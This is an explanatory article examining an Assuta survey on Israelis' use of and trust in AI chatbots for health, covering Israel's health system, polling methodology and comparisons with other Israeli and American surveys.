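# The Assuta survey on Israelis' use of AI to assess their health

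## What did the Assuta survey find, and who carried it out?

In January 2026, Assuta Medical Centers, a network of private hospitals in Israel, reported the results of a survey on AI and health. According to Assuta, 54% of Israelis sometimes use AI to assess their medical condition, and 56% trust AI interpretations of diagnoses. For most people, "AI" here means a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Gemini.

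The figures carry Assuta's name, but no information is available on the polling firm, sample size, population surveyed, dates or survey mode. The question wording, answer options, breakdowns by age or sector, any other findings and any comment by Assuta are also unavailable.

The 54% figure describes a habit, though the word "sometimes" leaves its frequency open, while the 56% figure describes an attitude that people can hold without having the habit. Someone who has never used ChatGPT may expect it to explain a diagnosis well, while a daily user who has noticed its mistakes may not. The two figures also seem to concern different stages of an illness. A person assessing a condition may have only a symptom, such as a rash or a persistent headache. Interpreting a diagnosis would normally come later, after a doctor has made one.

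### Assuta and its owner

Assuta, whose name is Aramaic for healing, is the largest private hospital network in Israel. It began as a private hospital that opened in Tel Aviv in the 1930s. Its main hospital is in Ramat HaHayal, a business district in north-east Tel Aviv, and it has hospitals and clinics in several other cities. It mostly sells planned care, including operations, MRI and CT scans, fertility treatment and specialist consultations. Many of the surgeons who operate there hold their main posts in public hospitals and see private patients after hours. But in Ashdod, on the southern coast, Assuta runs a general hospital that opened in 2017, has an emergency department and is part of the public system.

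The private side is growing. In July 2026 Assuta held an opening ceremony for "Assuta Experts", a centre that forms the first stage of a new hospital in Rishon LeZion, south of Tel Aviv. Hadar's *A New Hospital Will Open in Rishon LeZion in a Few Months* (2026) reports that the finished hospital will be five times the size of the present building, with a fortified floor devoted to fertility care and a forecast of tens of thousands of operations a year. The plans also include AI systems in all admission and imaging work.

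Assuta, Israel's largest seller of private operations, belongs to Maccabi Healthcare Services. Maccabi is one of the country's four health funds, the non-profit organisations that provide public health care to residents. People in Israeli health policy have argued for years about a body inside the public insurance system owning a seller of private operations.

Assuta has conflicting interests in the subject of its survey. It earns money when people see specialists and have scans, and some of those people may now ask a chatbot first. It also uses medical AI. Neither interest is evidence that anyone distorted the figures.

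### How Israelis reach a doctor, and who pays

The National Health Insurance Law of 1994, in force since January 1995, entitles every resident of Israel to a fixed list of medical services, known as the health basket. Residents choose one of four health funds. Clalit has about half the population, Maccabi about a quarter, and Meuhedet and Leumit share the rest. A fund must accept anyone who applies, whatever their age or state of health, and members can switch funds. The money comes from an income-related health tax and the state budget. The state divides most of it among the funds by a formula that gives more for members who are likely to need more care, especially the elderly.

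Israelis can buy two kinds of voluntary insurance in addition to this. Each fund sells supplementary insurance to its own members, and most Israelis have it. The fund cannot turn a member away, and the premium depends on age, not on medical history. This insurance typically covers a second opinion from a specialist outside the fund and surgery in a private hospital by a surgeon the patient chooses. Insurance companies sell commercial policies, which can also pay for private surgery and often for drugs outside the basket or treatment abroad. Unlike the funds, the companies can ask about an applicant's health and refuse cover or exclude an existing illness.

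Somebody with a painful knee would usually start with a family doctor at their fund. Depending on the fund and the specialty, the next step is either a referral or a direct booking with a specialist, in this case an orthopaedist. The orthopaedist may want an MRI scan, for which the fund has to give its approval. If the scan leads to surgery, the routes divide:

- In a public hospital the fund covers the operation by sending the hospital a payment undertaking, which Israelis know as Form 17. The hospital decides who operates. Outside Jerusalem, public hospitals generally do not let Israeli patients pay to choose their surgeon.
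- With supplementary insurance, the patient can pick a surgeon from the fund's list and have the operation in a private hospital such as one of Assuta's. The patient pays a share of the cost.
- With a commercial policy, the insurance company pays for the private operation, within the terms of the policy.
- With neither, the patient can still go private and pay the whole bill.

A private hospital's customers are mostly people who also belong to the public system, and many of them come to save time. Israel's Central Bureau of Statistics found in its Social Survey that 1.2 million Israelis had turned to private medicine, mainly to get an earlier appointment. Hadar (2026) reports in *A Million Israelis Waited More Than a Month for a Specialist* that about a million Israelis had waited more than a month for a specialist, including more than 300,000 who had waited over three months. Among people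 who had been to an emergency department, 61% complained about the wait.

The complaint was in the news in the same month as Assuta's figures. On January 15, 2026, the business newspaper TheMarker published Engel's (2026) *They Gave Me an Appointment for 2027*, whose title came from complaints that members leave on their funds' Facebook pages. One member could find no hearing test for a hearing aid before 2027. The article also covered a survey on appointments. More than half of the respondents said they would travel over 20 kilometres to be seen sooner, and most had used private medicine more than once in a year. A third admitted not turning up for an appointment they had booked, which is part of why the queues are long.

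Still, 89% of the Israeli public were satisfied with their health fund in 2024, according to the Myers-JDC-Brookdale Institute's *High Satisfaction with the Health System Persisted During the War* (2025). The institute, a social research centre in Jerusalem, has tracked opinion on the health system since 1995 with the Health Ministry's support. It conducted these interviews between June and December 2024, during the war, and its researchers also noted problems with appointments. In *The Health Ministry Checked*, Weinreb (2026) used a Health Ministry report and found that Israelis wait less for scans than patients in other public health systems, although the gap between the centre of the country and its outlying regions remains considerable.

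So the typical Israeli who asks a chatbot a medical question has a family doctor and insurance and is fairly content with both, but may not be able to see a specialist within the week.

### What assessing a condition with a chatbot involves

A chatbot writes its answer piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of the text before it, rather than looking up a patient's illness in a medical textbook. Its language model has learned from a very large body of text, which includes medical writing of every quality. Companies then train the model further so that its answers are helpful and cautious, and many chatbots can also search the web before they reply. The answers often read as if a well-informed doctor had written them. But a chatbot can't physically examine the user, and it has no medical file unless the user supplies one. It works from what the person types, says or uploads, and people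 leave out details, often because they don't know those details matter.

The simplest use is to describe symptoms. Swenson and Sanders (2026), in *Why so many Americans are using AI for health guidance*, give the example of Tiffany Davis, a 42-year-old in Texas who takes weight-loss injections. When she has a question about anything she experiences while on the drug, she tells ChatGPT how she is feeling instead of ringing her doctor. Her question is narrow because she already knows what she is taking and roughly what to expect from it. Someone who types "pain in my chest since this morning" wants what doctors and nurses call triage, a much harder judgement about whether to wait, book an appointment or call an ambulance.

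Test results are another common starting point. Israeli health funds post laboratory results to members' online accounts, so a patient can see a number marked as abnormal before a doctor has explained it. A patient with low ferritin, for example, might paste in the table and ask what it means. A good answer would say that ferritin reflects the body's store of iron, that a low value usually means the store is running down, and that the causes range from diet and heavy periods to slow bleeding in the gut. Which cause applies depends on the patient's age, sex, history and earlier tests, and a doctor with the file open already has most of that information.

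Assuta's 56% figure concerns the diagnosis itself. A patient may come home with a letter or scan report full of unfamiliar words and ask a chatbot to put it in plain language. The chatbot then starts from a doctor's conclusion, and much of its work is closer to translation than to medicine. It can still go wrong in a way that is hard to notice. For example, it may accurately describe a bulging disc mentioned in a back scan report without addressing whether the disc is causing the patient's pain. Many people with no back pain have a bulging disc. People may also use "AI interpretation of a diagnosis" more loosely to mean a diagnosis that the AI has proposed by itself, and trusting that is bolder than trusting an explanation.

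An American poll for the Ohio State University Wexner Medical Center (2026) gives some idea of how common each use is. Respondents used AI to understand symptoms (62%), to explain test results (44%), to compare treatments (25%) and to prepare for medical appointments (20%). The first three could count as "assessing a medical condition", though preparing for appointments might not.

Other pollsters divide the subject differently. The West Health-Gallup research partnership asks Americans, topic by topic, whether they have used an AI tool or chatbot for information or advice in the past 30 days. In its latest figures, 15% had done so about a diagnosis or medical condition, 18% about the side effects of medicines and 24% about nutrition or exercise. Someone who had asked only about side effects would answer no on the first topic and yes on the second, but could reasonably answer yes or no to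 one broad question about using AI to assess their health.

What counts as "AI" is also unclear. Search engines now place an AI-written summary above their ordinary results, so someone who thinks they are googling a symptom may be reading a language model's answer. The physician and journalist Itay Gal covers both search engines and AI in his advice to Israeli readers, *How to Search for Symptoms on Google and AI Without Going Crazy*. He writes that a medical search begins with a simple question and can lead within minutes to frightening information about rare and serious diseases. He tells people to word the question precisely and learn the tools' limits, and he does not regard them as a replacement for a doctor.

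### Base, sample and margin of error

Three terms from polling are necessary for reading any of these percentages.

In November 2026, The Yeshiva World's *AI RELIANCE* (2026) reported that 78% of Israelis who had used AI tools in the previous month had looked for information on health and medicine. The base of that percentage, meaning the group it is a share of, is recent AI users, not all Israelis. A headline can easily omit this distinction. If, for illustration, half of all adults had used AI that month, the 78% would equal 39% of all adults.

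A representative sample is a group of respondents whom the pollster has chosen or weighted to match the population on traits such as age, sex and region. In Israel, religion and language also matter, since Arab citizens make up about a fifth of the population and ultra-Orthodox Jews more than a tenth, and an online poll in Hebrew can easily miss many people in both groups. Readers can expect a pollster to report whom it surveyed, when, and how it recruited them. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, states for example that for its analysis of AI in health care it surveyed 3,488 US adults between June 22 and 28, 2026, all members of its American Trends Panel, a standing group that Pew recruits mainly by drawing home addresses at random.

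The margin of error is the range around a survey percentage that allows for chance in who ended up in the sample, usually at 95% confidence. For a result near 50% from a simple random sample of 1,000 people, it is about 3 percentage points in either direction, and halving it takes four times as many respondents. The margin doesn't include other errors, such as those from a question that people misunderstand or a sample that leaves out people who never go online, which can shift a result by far more.

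## How much can the two percentages show?

Most people who repeat Assuta's 54% will say "more than half of Israelis". Whether that is safe depends first on how many people answered. For a random sample, pollsters calculate the margin of error at 95% confidence as

1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n)

where p is the result as a fraction and n is the number of respondents. The square root gives the standard error, roughly the typical distance between a sample's result and the true figure. About 95% of random samples land within 1.96 standard errors of the truth.

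For 54%, p(1−p) is 0.54 × 0.46, or 0.2484. Assuta's sample size, n, is unknown, but 500 and 1,000 are both realistic for an Israeli poll. The Israeli Medical Association commissioned a survey of 500 adults on private medicine, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Public demands increase in funds for public medical institutions*. The newspaper also covered a pre-election survey for the Israeli Internet Association that had 1,005 respondents.

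- With 500 respondents, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points and the margin is 4.4, so the range runs from 49.6% to 58.4%.
- With 1,000 respondents, the standard error is 1.6 points and the margin is 3.1, so the range runs from 50.9% to 57.1%.

"Over half" is therefore secure only if the survey had about 600 respondents or more. The 56% for trust would stay above half even with 500 respondents, with a range of 51.6% to 60.4%.

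Weighting widens these margins. If too few elderly women answer, for instance, the pollster counts each of them more heavily, which makes the result less precise than the sample size suggests. Pollsters call the resulting increase in variance a design effect. With a design effect of 1.7, a sample of 1,000 is only as precise as a simple random sample of 588, so "over half" is again uncertain.

Smaller groups have wider margins of error. *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023), an explainer from the American Association for Public Opinion Research, gives a margin of 6.9 percentage points for a subgroup of 200. A proportionate sample of 1,000 Israelis would include about 200 Arab citizens, so a separate figure for them would be rough.

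### If the respondents came from an internet panel

The margin-of-error formula holds only for random sampling. When everyone in the population has a known chance of selection, pollsters can calculate how far luck alone is likely to push the result. People sign up for an opt-in internet panel themselves, often for small payments, and the polling company invites some of them to each survey, so nobody knows what chance a given Israeli had of taking part. The formula still gives 3.1 points for a sample of 1,000, but that number no longer measures how far the survey result is likely to be from the figure for the whole population.

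AAPOR therefore limits the margin of sampling error to probability-based surveys. Pollsters who use opt-in panels sometimes publish a "credibility interval" instead. It has the same plus-or-minus form but depends on a statistical model whose assumptions may be hard to check. The American pollster Gary Langer took a stricter position at AAPOR's 2026 conference. His *Opt-in Online Research* (2026) quotes the association's own judgment that reporting a margin of sampling error for an opt-in sample is "misleading".

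If Assuta used an internet panel, its survey probably overstates AI use. Everybody on such a panel is online and used to typing answers into a screen, and such people are probably more willing than others to ask a chatbot about a rash. Weighting by age and sex can't fully correct this, because a 75-year-old who fills in web surveys differs from a 75-year-old who has no internet connection. Suppose a tenth of adults are offline and never use AI, and 54% is right for the rest. The figure for all adults would then be 0.9 × 54%, or 48.6%. If 7.4% of adults were offline, it would be 50%.

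Pollsters can reach these people. West Health says its survey with Gallup included printed questionnaires mailed to Americans without regular internet access. In Israel, the Israel Democracy Institute's *The Israeli Voice Index for January 2026* (2026) used the telephone as well as the internet.

An opt-in sample can still come close to the truth. *The Accuracy of Measurements*, which compares probability and non-probability samples, cites studies in which non-probability samples were consistently less accurate, "sometimes strikingly so". But it also quotes an AAPOR task force that found such samples had often performed well in election polling and that methods had evolved. Election pollsters can check their methods against a vote count, but there is no comparable count of people who ask ChatGPT about their health. Even if a press release called the sample "representative", that wouldn't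 show the percentages were accurate. Kohler, Cornesse and Lengfeld drafted a statement for the European Survey Research Association that warns journalists about pollsters who use the word to defend poor work.

A bigger sample does little to reduce errors of this kind. In *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, Dominitz and Manski (2024) propose a measure that includes them, the square root of the largest plausible mean square error. Mean square error is the sampling variance plus the square of the bias. For Assuta, 1,000 respondents would give a standard error of 1.6 points. If the people missing from the sample could shift the result by up to 4 points, the measure would be √(1.6² + 4²), or 4.3 points. Doubling the sample to 2,000 would lower it only to 4.2.

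### What respondents may have meant

Even with a perfect sample, we wouldn't know what respondents thought they were agreeing to when, for example, they answered "sometimes". If the choices were "never", "rarely", "sometimes" and "often", the 54% may be only those who picked "sometimes", in which case the headline understates use by leaving out those who picked "often". Or Assuta may have combined every answer except "never", so that the 54% includes people who tried it once and gave up. Israeli surveys do combine answers in this way. For example, the Internet Association's figure of 71% for people who had encountered false information about the elections included both "frequently" and "occasionally".

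The figure is also reported without a time period. Someone who asked AI about a sore throat two years ago could reasonably say yes when asked whether they "sometimes" do this, but would say no if asked only about the past month. A report can omit the time period even when the questionnaire specified one. West Health-Gallup asked only about the past 30 days, but a heading above the results describes people who have "ever" used AI for health information.

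"Assess" is even vaguer. It could cover both someone who checks whether a cold normally lasts ten days and someone who decides from a chatbot's answer that a lump is harmless. The Ohio State University Wexner Medical Center poll had a more precise item about using AI to understand symptoms "before deciding whether to seek medical care". Assuta's 54% may include many people who had no such decision to make.

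People can trust AI fully or partly, so a survey's headline figure can vary greatly depending on which answers the pollster counts as trust. Fierce Pharma's *AI medical advice changes care decisions of most users* covers an American survey by eHealth, a company that sells health insurance online. More than four-fifths of AI users said they trusted its medical advice, but only 29% had complete faith in it. The article attributes the 29% to "Americans" and the larger figure to AI users, so the two figures may not describe the same group. If Assuta's 56% combines full and partial trust, most of it could be partial trust, from people who would accept AI's plain-language explanation of a scan report but still call their doctor.

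The percentages also depend on how Assuta counted any undecided respondents. If 15% of respondents had answered "don't know" and Assuta had left them out, 56% of the remainder would be just under 48% of the whole sample.

### Do the people who use AI also trust it?

The two percentages don't establish that most Israelis consult AI about their health and believe what it tells them, even if both figures are exact and describe all adults.

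If 54 out of 100 people use AI to assess their health and 56 trust its interpretations, at least 10 must do both, because the two groups add up to 110. At most 54 can do both, since there are only 54 users. Trust among users is therefore between 10 out of 54 (about 19%) and 54 out of 54 (100%). The middle column below shows the result if using AI and trusting it were unrelated.

| Out of 100 people | Smallest overlap | Use and trust unrelated | Largest overlap |
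|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI and trust it | 10 | 30 | 54 |
| Use AI but don't trust it | 44 | 24 | 0 |
| Trust AI but don't use it | 46 | 26 | 2 |
| Neither | 0 | 20 | 44 |
| Share of users who trust it | 19% | 56% | 100% |
| Share of non-users who trust it | 100% | 56% | 4% |

The smallest overlap is hard to believe, because every non-user would have to trust AI while most users did not. People usually turn to sources they trust, so the true number is probably to the right of the middle column. That is a guess about human behaviour and isn't based on Assuta's percentages.

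An American survey shows how much the missing information can matter. According to Angus Reid Forum USA's *Americans Skip the Bot Doc*, 44% of 1,043 respondents trusted AI in health care and 14% used it for health or wellness. From those two figures alone, trust among users could be anything from 0% to 100%. The researchers also measured trust among users separately and found that it was 88%. EMARKETER's *Consumer trust in AI healthcare slips as familiarity proves key* puts trust among non-users at 38%. Out of every 100 Americans, then, about 12 used AI and trusted it, and about 33 trusted it without using it. Although users were much more likely to trust AI, nearly three-quarters of the people who trusted it were non-users. Use was much rarer than in Assuta's survey, so the same proportions can't be assumed to apply in Israel.

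If Assuta put the trust question only to people who use AI, trust among users would be 56%, with no need for bounds. About 30% of all adults would both use AI and trust it, and another 24% would use it without trusting it. The margin of error would grow from 3.1 to 4.2 points, because only about 540 people in a sample of 1,000 would have answered the question.

The published figures also don't show that trust is more widespread than use. If both questions went to the same 1,000 people, the margin of error on the 2-point gap depends on how many of them answered the two questions differently. It is about 0.9 points if as few as possible did, and 5.9 points if as many as possible did.

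### The sponsor, and what it could disclose

Assuta had ordinary reasons to run this survey. A hospital network benefits from knowing what patients have read before they arrive, and a striking percentage gets its name in the news. Assuta also has a stake in medical AI. The Jerusalem Post's *Assuta, Microsoft develop AI doctors' assistant to transcribe, document visits* describes an Assuta tool that will read a patient's record before an appointment and transcribe the conversation during it. CTech's *Assuta Medical Centers* records that Assuta's innovation arm was already forming partnerships with health technology start-ups in 2022.

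It is hard to say which result would have suited Assuta best. High trust in AI helps a company that is introducing AI tools. High use of chatbots could support a warning to see a real specialist, and Assuta also sells specialists' services. Low figures would have been less newsworthy but would have done the business little harm.

Health care organisations that sponsor surveys do publish results unfavourable to AI. The Ohio State medical centre hired the polling firm SSRS, which interviewed 1,007 American adults between January 16 and 20, 2026. Only 42% were open to AI as part of their care, down from 52% in 2024. Readers can judge the survey without having to trust the centre, because it named the pollster, the dates and the type of sample.

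A survey's sponsor can usually get a convenient headline without inventing numbers, because it chooses the questions, their order and which answers to release. Starting with several questions about long waits for specialists, for example, may lead people to speak more favourably of chatbots. If Assuta asked twenty questions and publicised only the two most striking results, both could be accurate and still give a lopsided impression of the whole survey.

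Professional codes deal with this by requiring disclosure. AAPOR's *Disclosure Standards*, part of a code the association revised in June 2026, require researchers to report who paid for a survey and who conducted it, the exact wording and answer options, and any earlier questions likely to have influenced the replies. They must also give the population, the recruitment method, the dates, the number of interviews and the weighting. If the sample is opt-in, they must say so, and they may give a measure of precision only if they explain the model behind it. One of the newest rules requires them to state whether any "respondents" were AI-generated.

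AAPOR's code has no legal force in Israel, but there are international equivalents. The World Association for Public Opinion Research (WAPOR) reviewed AAPOR's code, along with the joint code of the International Chamber of Commerce and the market-research association ESOMAR, before issuing its own *Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2021). Under AAPOR's rules, when a client releases the results of a survey it paid for, requests for the methods go to the client, which here would be Assuta.

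The questionnaire would clarify the two percentages the most, because it would show what "sometimes", "assess" and "trust" meant and who answered each question. A table of trust among users and non-users would replace the range of 19% to 100% with a single number. The recruitment method also matters, because a web-only panel could overstate use by several points. The sample size is less important, unless it turns out to be well below 600.

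News coverage can't replace these documents. For one survey by the health fund Maccabi, Globes' *Health survey* reports that 55% turn "first and foremost" to an internet search for medical information, while The Yeshiva World's *MENTAL HEALTH CRISIS* reports that 57% search online. Both report that 50% turn to doctors and medical staff. In each article the shares total more than 100%, so respondents must have been able to choose more than one source, and "first and foremost" can't be quite right.

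Some newsrooms refuse to report a poll without this information. The American broadcaster ABC News requires the names of the sponsor and the fieldwork company, a detailed description of the method, the full questionnaire and the complete results, even for proprietary research. It also rejects samples drawn entirely from opt-in internet panels. Under those rules, its journalists could not report Assuta's 54% and 56% until Assuta released the details.

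## Do other Israeli surveys find the same?

Other Israeli surveys roughly match Assuta's findings on trust, but their figures for use differ from Assuta's and from each other. One found that 32% of Israelis use AI for medical information, while another reports a figure of 78% for asking AI about health. Much of that gap is probably because the percentages describe different groups and the pollsters asked different questions.

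### The Maccabi survey

The nearest survey in time comes from Assuta's owner, the health fund Maccabi, which published it on December 31, 2025. According to Globes, Maccabi surveyed a representative sample of 1,100 people aged 20 to 75 in October and November 2025, immediately after the Gaza ceasefire. Maccabi has run such surveys for years to track how Israelis see their own health, so AI was one topic among many, along with sleep, smoking and sugary drinks.

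Respondents said they turn most often to a general internet search for medical information (55%), followed by doctors and medical staff (50%). Health fund websites and family and friends ranked lower. More respondents use AI tools (32%) than social media (27%) for this purpose. Some 21% said they trust AI's medical recommendations to a very high degree, and 40% to a moderate degree.

If everyone was asked the trust question, 61% of respondents trust AI's recommendations at least moderately. Only 32% use AI as a source, so at least 29% trust it without using it. In the American figures, too, most people who trusted AI in health care were not users.

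Common ownership would be a reason for caution if Maccabi's results matched Assuta's closely. On use, they are 22 points apart.

### The Neaman Institute study

On November 19, 2026, four Israeli organisations published a study of how Israelis find information and which sources they trust. They were the Samuel Neaman Institute, a policy research institute at the Technion in Haifa; Shenkar, a college of engineering and design; Wikimedia Israel, which supports Wikipedia; and the Israel Internet Association. *78% Ask About Health, Only 25% Write Code* (Trabelsi Hadad, 2026) reports a sample of 1,226 people aged 18 and over, representative of the Jewish and Arab population.

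Health was the second most common reason for using AI (78%), after curiosity (85%). Other reasons included understanding concepts (71%), getting tips and advice (70%), following the news (55%) and writing code (25%).

Only 53% knew that AI can present incorrect information, and about 38% compared its answers with other sources. If both percentages describe the same group, at least 15% of that group knew that AI can be wrong but didn't compare its answers with other sources. The 38% covers answers on every subject, and people may check medical answers more often than, for example, recipes. The Technion's *Who says that's true?* describes a study that followed 30 people as they used Google and generative AI to work through everyday dilemmas about science, health and food. The researchers found that people check information differently when it comes from AI, but 30 participants are too few to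 estimate how many Israelis check medical answers.

Another result from the Neaman study seems to conflict with the 38%. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Israelis use AI for everything from medicine to news, but rarely fact-check*, 55% regularly read AI-generated summaries and then consult additional sources, while 28% rely on the summaries alone. Perhaps people check search-engine summaries more often because the links are right below them, whereas checking a chatbot's answer usually means starting a new search.

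Younger people use AI more and know more about its faults. Among those aged 18 to 34, 41% use chatbots daily and 61% know that AI can be wrong, compared with 16% and 41% of those aged 55 and over. Trabelsi Hadad reports that, in general, the groups that use AI less are also less aware of its limits.

The gap between Jewish and Arab respondents is even wider, with 59% of Jews and 29% of Arabs aware that AI can be wrong. A proportionate sample of this size would include about 245 Arab respondents, so the margin of error for the 29% would be nearly 6 points, too small for chance to explain a 30-point gap. Low awareness doesn't seem to go with reluctance to use AI for serious decisions. CTech's *ChatGPT reaches 88% usage in Israel, beating Instagram* (2026) covers another survey, in which 39.6% of Arab respondents and 22.2% of Jewish respondents were open to using AI to help them decide how to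 vote.

### Whom the 78% describes

Journalists have reported the 78% as a share of three different groups. The Jerusalem Post describes it as a share of respondents and the accompanying 85% as a share of Israelis. Trabelsi Hadad describes both as shares of users. The Yeshiva World is the most specific, describing the 78% as a share of Israelis who had used AI tools in the previous month.

The Yeshiva World's article misreports the quarter who write code with AI as a quarter who use it "for writing". But a journalist is more likely to drop a detail like "during the previous month" than to invent it, and Trabelsi Hadad's account also limits the figure to users.

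A rough calculation supports this reading. People aged 55 and over make up about three-tenths of Israeli adults, and almost three in four of them use AI at least occasionally. For 85% of all adults to have used AI out of curiosity, all of those older users and about 90% of people under 55 would have to have done so. That is possible but hard to believe, so the 78% is almost certainly a share of AI users. It is probably also limited to the past month, but only The Yeshiva World reports that limit.

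### Could 78% and 54% both be right?

If 78% of past-month AI users ask it about health, about 69% of adults (54 ÷ 78) would have to be past-month users to match Assuta's figure of 54% of all adults. If Assuta had 1,000 respondents, its margin of error would widen that 69% to a range of 65% to 73%.

| Past-month AI users among all adults | Adults who ask AI about health |
|---|---|
| 60% | 47% |
| 69% | 54% |
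| 80% | 62% |
| 90% | 70% |

The Neaman study implies that the share of adults who used AI in the past month is between roughly 30% and 90%. Its daily use figures, including 32% for people aged 35 to 54, average about 30% of adults, and past-month users must include all daily users. The share of older people who use AI at all rules out anything much above 90%. A figure of 69% is well within this range, but so are many others.

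Two other surveys suggest that the Assuta figure is too low. The first is the Israel Internet Association's "Israel Digital Trends 2026", which the Geocartography Research Institute conducted in May. CTech reports that 88% use ChatGPT, as do 82% of people aged 55 and over, but gives no time period. The 88% probably leaves out people who are offline, because JNS's *Quarter of Israelis may use AI to decide how to vote*, which appears to cover the same survey, describes the sample as 1,005 internet users.

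The second is the annual internet report of Bezeq, Israel's largest telephone company, based on a survey of 4,280 people conducted with the research firm Kantar. NEWSru.co.il's *96% of Israelis Use AI Tools* (2026) reports that 96% of respondents use AI tools and 60% do so almost daily. If 60% use AI almost daily, adding those who use it once a week or once a fortnight would probably bring the monthly figure well above 69%. But Bezeq's 60% is about twice the daily use in the Neaman study. The wording "almost daily" is unlikely to explain the whole difference, so one of the two samples is probably quite unrepresentative.

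Assuta's figures are also about ten months older than the Neaman study's, and Israelis took up AI quickly in between. Use of Google's Gemini, for example, rose from 49% in 2025 to 73% in 2026, according to CTech. The true figure could have risen from Assuta's 54% in January to 65% or 70% by November.

The calculation also leaves out people who hadn't used AI in the past month but would still have answered "sometimes" in Assuta's survey. If 60% of adults were past-month users and 18% of everyone else had also asked AI about their health at some point, the total would again be 54%. The two surveys can therefore both be right, but nobody measured the 69%, which follows from one simple assumption.

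Bezeq's report also found that 56% of users have shared health data with AI, according to *96% of Israelis Use AI* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet Sun Media. If "users" means all AI users, that is 54% of respondents, exactly Assuta's figure. But the 56% follows a sentence about the half of respondents who are willing to give AI personal information. If it describes only them, it is 28% of respondents, which is closer to Maccabi's result. The match with Assuta could easily be a coincidence.

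### Why Maccabi's figure is so much lower

Neither chance nor Maccabi's age limit explains the 22-point gap between its 32% and Assuta's 54%. With 1,100 respondents, the margin of error on Maccabi's figure is about 2.8 points. Maccabi left out people over 75, who probably use AI less than average, so including them would have lowered its figure and widened the gap.

Growth in use is also unlikely to explain the difference, although the available figures can't rule it out. Maccabi finished its fieldwork in November 2025 and Assuta reported in January 2026, so the share of users would have had to rise by more than two-thirds in about three months.

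The remaining possible explanation is that the surveys asked different questions. Maccabi asked about sources of medical information, while Assuta apparently asked whether people ever use AI in a particular way. Someone who reads health websites every week and has tried ChatGPT twice might leave AI out of a list of sources but still answer "sometimes" to Assuta's question. Only 50% of Maccabi's respondents named doctors and medical staff, although everyone in Israel belongs to a health fund and far more than half of Israelis must get some medical information from a doctor. Respondents therefore seem to have named only the sources they rely on most.

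American polls show how much answers to the two kinds of question can differ. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found in its *Poll* (2026) that 32% of adults had turned to an AI chatbot for health information in the past year. But when YouGov asked Americans where they turn first for health information, only 8% named AI tools. These were separate polls, so they may differ in more than wording. The effect of wording should also be smaller in Maccabi's survey, because its respondents could name several sources.

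Search engines' AI summaries may account for some of the rest. Someone who reads them could have told Maccabi "internet search" and told Assuta that they use AI. Since 55% named internet search and 32% named AI, at least 23% must have named search without naming AI. That would be just enough to fill the 22-point gap if nearly all of them read the summaries and thought of them as AI, but probably only some did.

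Both explanations are guesses. A pollster could test the first by asking a random half of a sample Maccabi's question and the other half Assuta's. They could test the second simply by asking people who search online whether they read the AI summaries and whether they count that as using AI.

Another difference makes the gap harder to explain. Maccabi asked about "medical information," which is broader than one's own condition because it includes questions about a parent's medicine or a child's vaccination. Other things being equal, Maccabi should have found more AI use than Assuta.

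### Trust

Maccabi's two levels of trust add up to 61%, compared with Assuta's 56%. If Assuta had 500 respondents, chance could explain the 5-point gap. With 1,000, the gap would be slightly larger than chance would normally produce, but still a small difference between two surveys that asked about different things.

The Assuta and Maccabi surveys agree only if moderate trust is counted. If Assuta's 56% includes only people who trust AI a great deal, it is far above Maccabi's comparable figure of 21%. It seems more likely that Assuta also counted moderate trust, because other Israeli surveys also find that strong trust is rare. In Bezeq's survey, just over 15% of users trust AI tools completely. Sun Media adds that 23% of users distrust the answers, up from 17% in 2025, which leaves about three-fifths in between. These figures are for AI in general, and people may be more careful about their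 health.

The Neaman study's results are a little lower than Assuta's. It found that 41% believe AI usually provides accurate facts and 50% believe its answers rest on up-to-date information. Even among people who use AI every day, 49% have high trust in it, slightly fewer than the 53% who have high trust in Wikipedia. Wikimedia Israel has an interest in that comparison, although the result is not very favorable to Wikipedia. When respondents had to choose, 29% preferred information from AI and 28% preferred Wikipedia.

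Assuta's figures allow for anywhere from 19% to 100% of users trusting AI's medical answers. The Neaman result for daily users also helps narrow that range. If trust in medical answers resembles trust in AI generally, the result suggests a figure of around half, or higher if moderate trust counts.

Maccabi's figure is higher than Assuta's, even though Maccabi asked about medical recommendations and Assuta asked about interpretations of diagnoses. This is unexpected because people should find an explanation easier to trust than advice on what to do. Differences in the answer options could be responsible, or respondents may not distinguish between explanations and advice.

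According to NEWSru.co.il, Bezeq's survey found that many Israelis act on AI's recommendations, especially on health and money, and that one in three accepts its advice even when unsure that it is right. Tali Poleg, Bezeq's deputy chief executive for marketing, thinks people do this because it relieves them of the burden of deciding.

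## Is Israel unusual compared with other countries?

Assuta's 54% is well above what most national surveys abroad have found. In the United States, estimates of the share of adults who use AI for their health range from 14%, in the Angus Reid Forum USA survey, to about a third. Part of the gap comes from differences in the questions, the periods they covered, and the people surveyed. At least one American figure looks as high as Israel's only because people quote it as a share of the wrong group.

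### American surveys

Rock Health, a firm that invests in and advises digital health companies, surveyed 8,000 American adults between December 1 and 23, 2025. Its report, *The tortoise and the hare of care*, says that 32% had ever turned to an AI chatbot for health information, up from 16% a year earlier. The 32% includes anyone who had used a chatbot for at least one of four things: a diagnosis based on symptoms, treatment options, information about medicines, or the very broad category of other health and wellness information. Of these users, 56% had asked for a diagnosis based on symptoms. They make up 18% of all adults, and their use is much closer to what Assuta's headline describes.

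Rock Health's sample matched the census on gender, age, region, race and income, but everyone answered in English on their own computer, phone or tablet. People with little schooling who answer web surveys are probably more comfortable with technology than those who don't. That may explain why Rock Health found no meaningful difference in use by income or education, whereas the Pew Research Center, whose panel also includes people who answer by telephone, found large ones. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 44% of college graduates used chatbots for health, compared with 23% of people with a high school education or less.

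Pew's questions are the closest match to Assuta's. In *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) report that 34% of American adults ever use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. A quarter use them to work out what is causing symptoms, and 22% use them to learn more about a doctor's diagnosis.

In the detailed results from Pew Research Center (2026), 51% of American adults said they ever use a chatbot. Pew asked only those people the health questions, and 50% of them said they use chatbots to find the cause of symptoms. That is about 25% of all American adults. A reader who mistook the 50% for a share of all adults would think that the United States and Israel were nearly level.

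### The base of Ohio State's 51%

Something similar seems to have happened with the poll SSRS conducted for the Ohio State University Wexner Medical Center in January 2026. According to the center's release, 51% of the adults surveyed relied on AI for important health decisions without consulting a medical professional. This became "half of Americans" in the video script for the center's *Public comfort with AI in health care falls, Ohio State survey finds* (2026). CIDRAP's *Polls show most Americans still prefer providers to AI for health advice* also gave the 51% as a share of all respondents.

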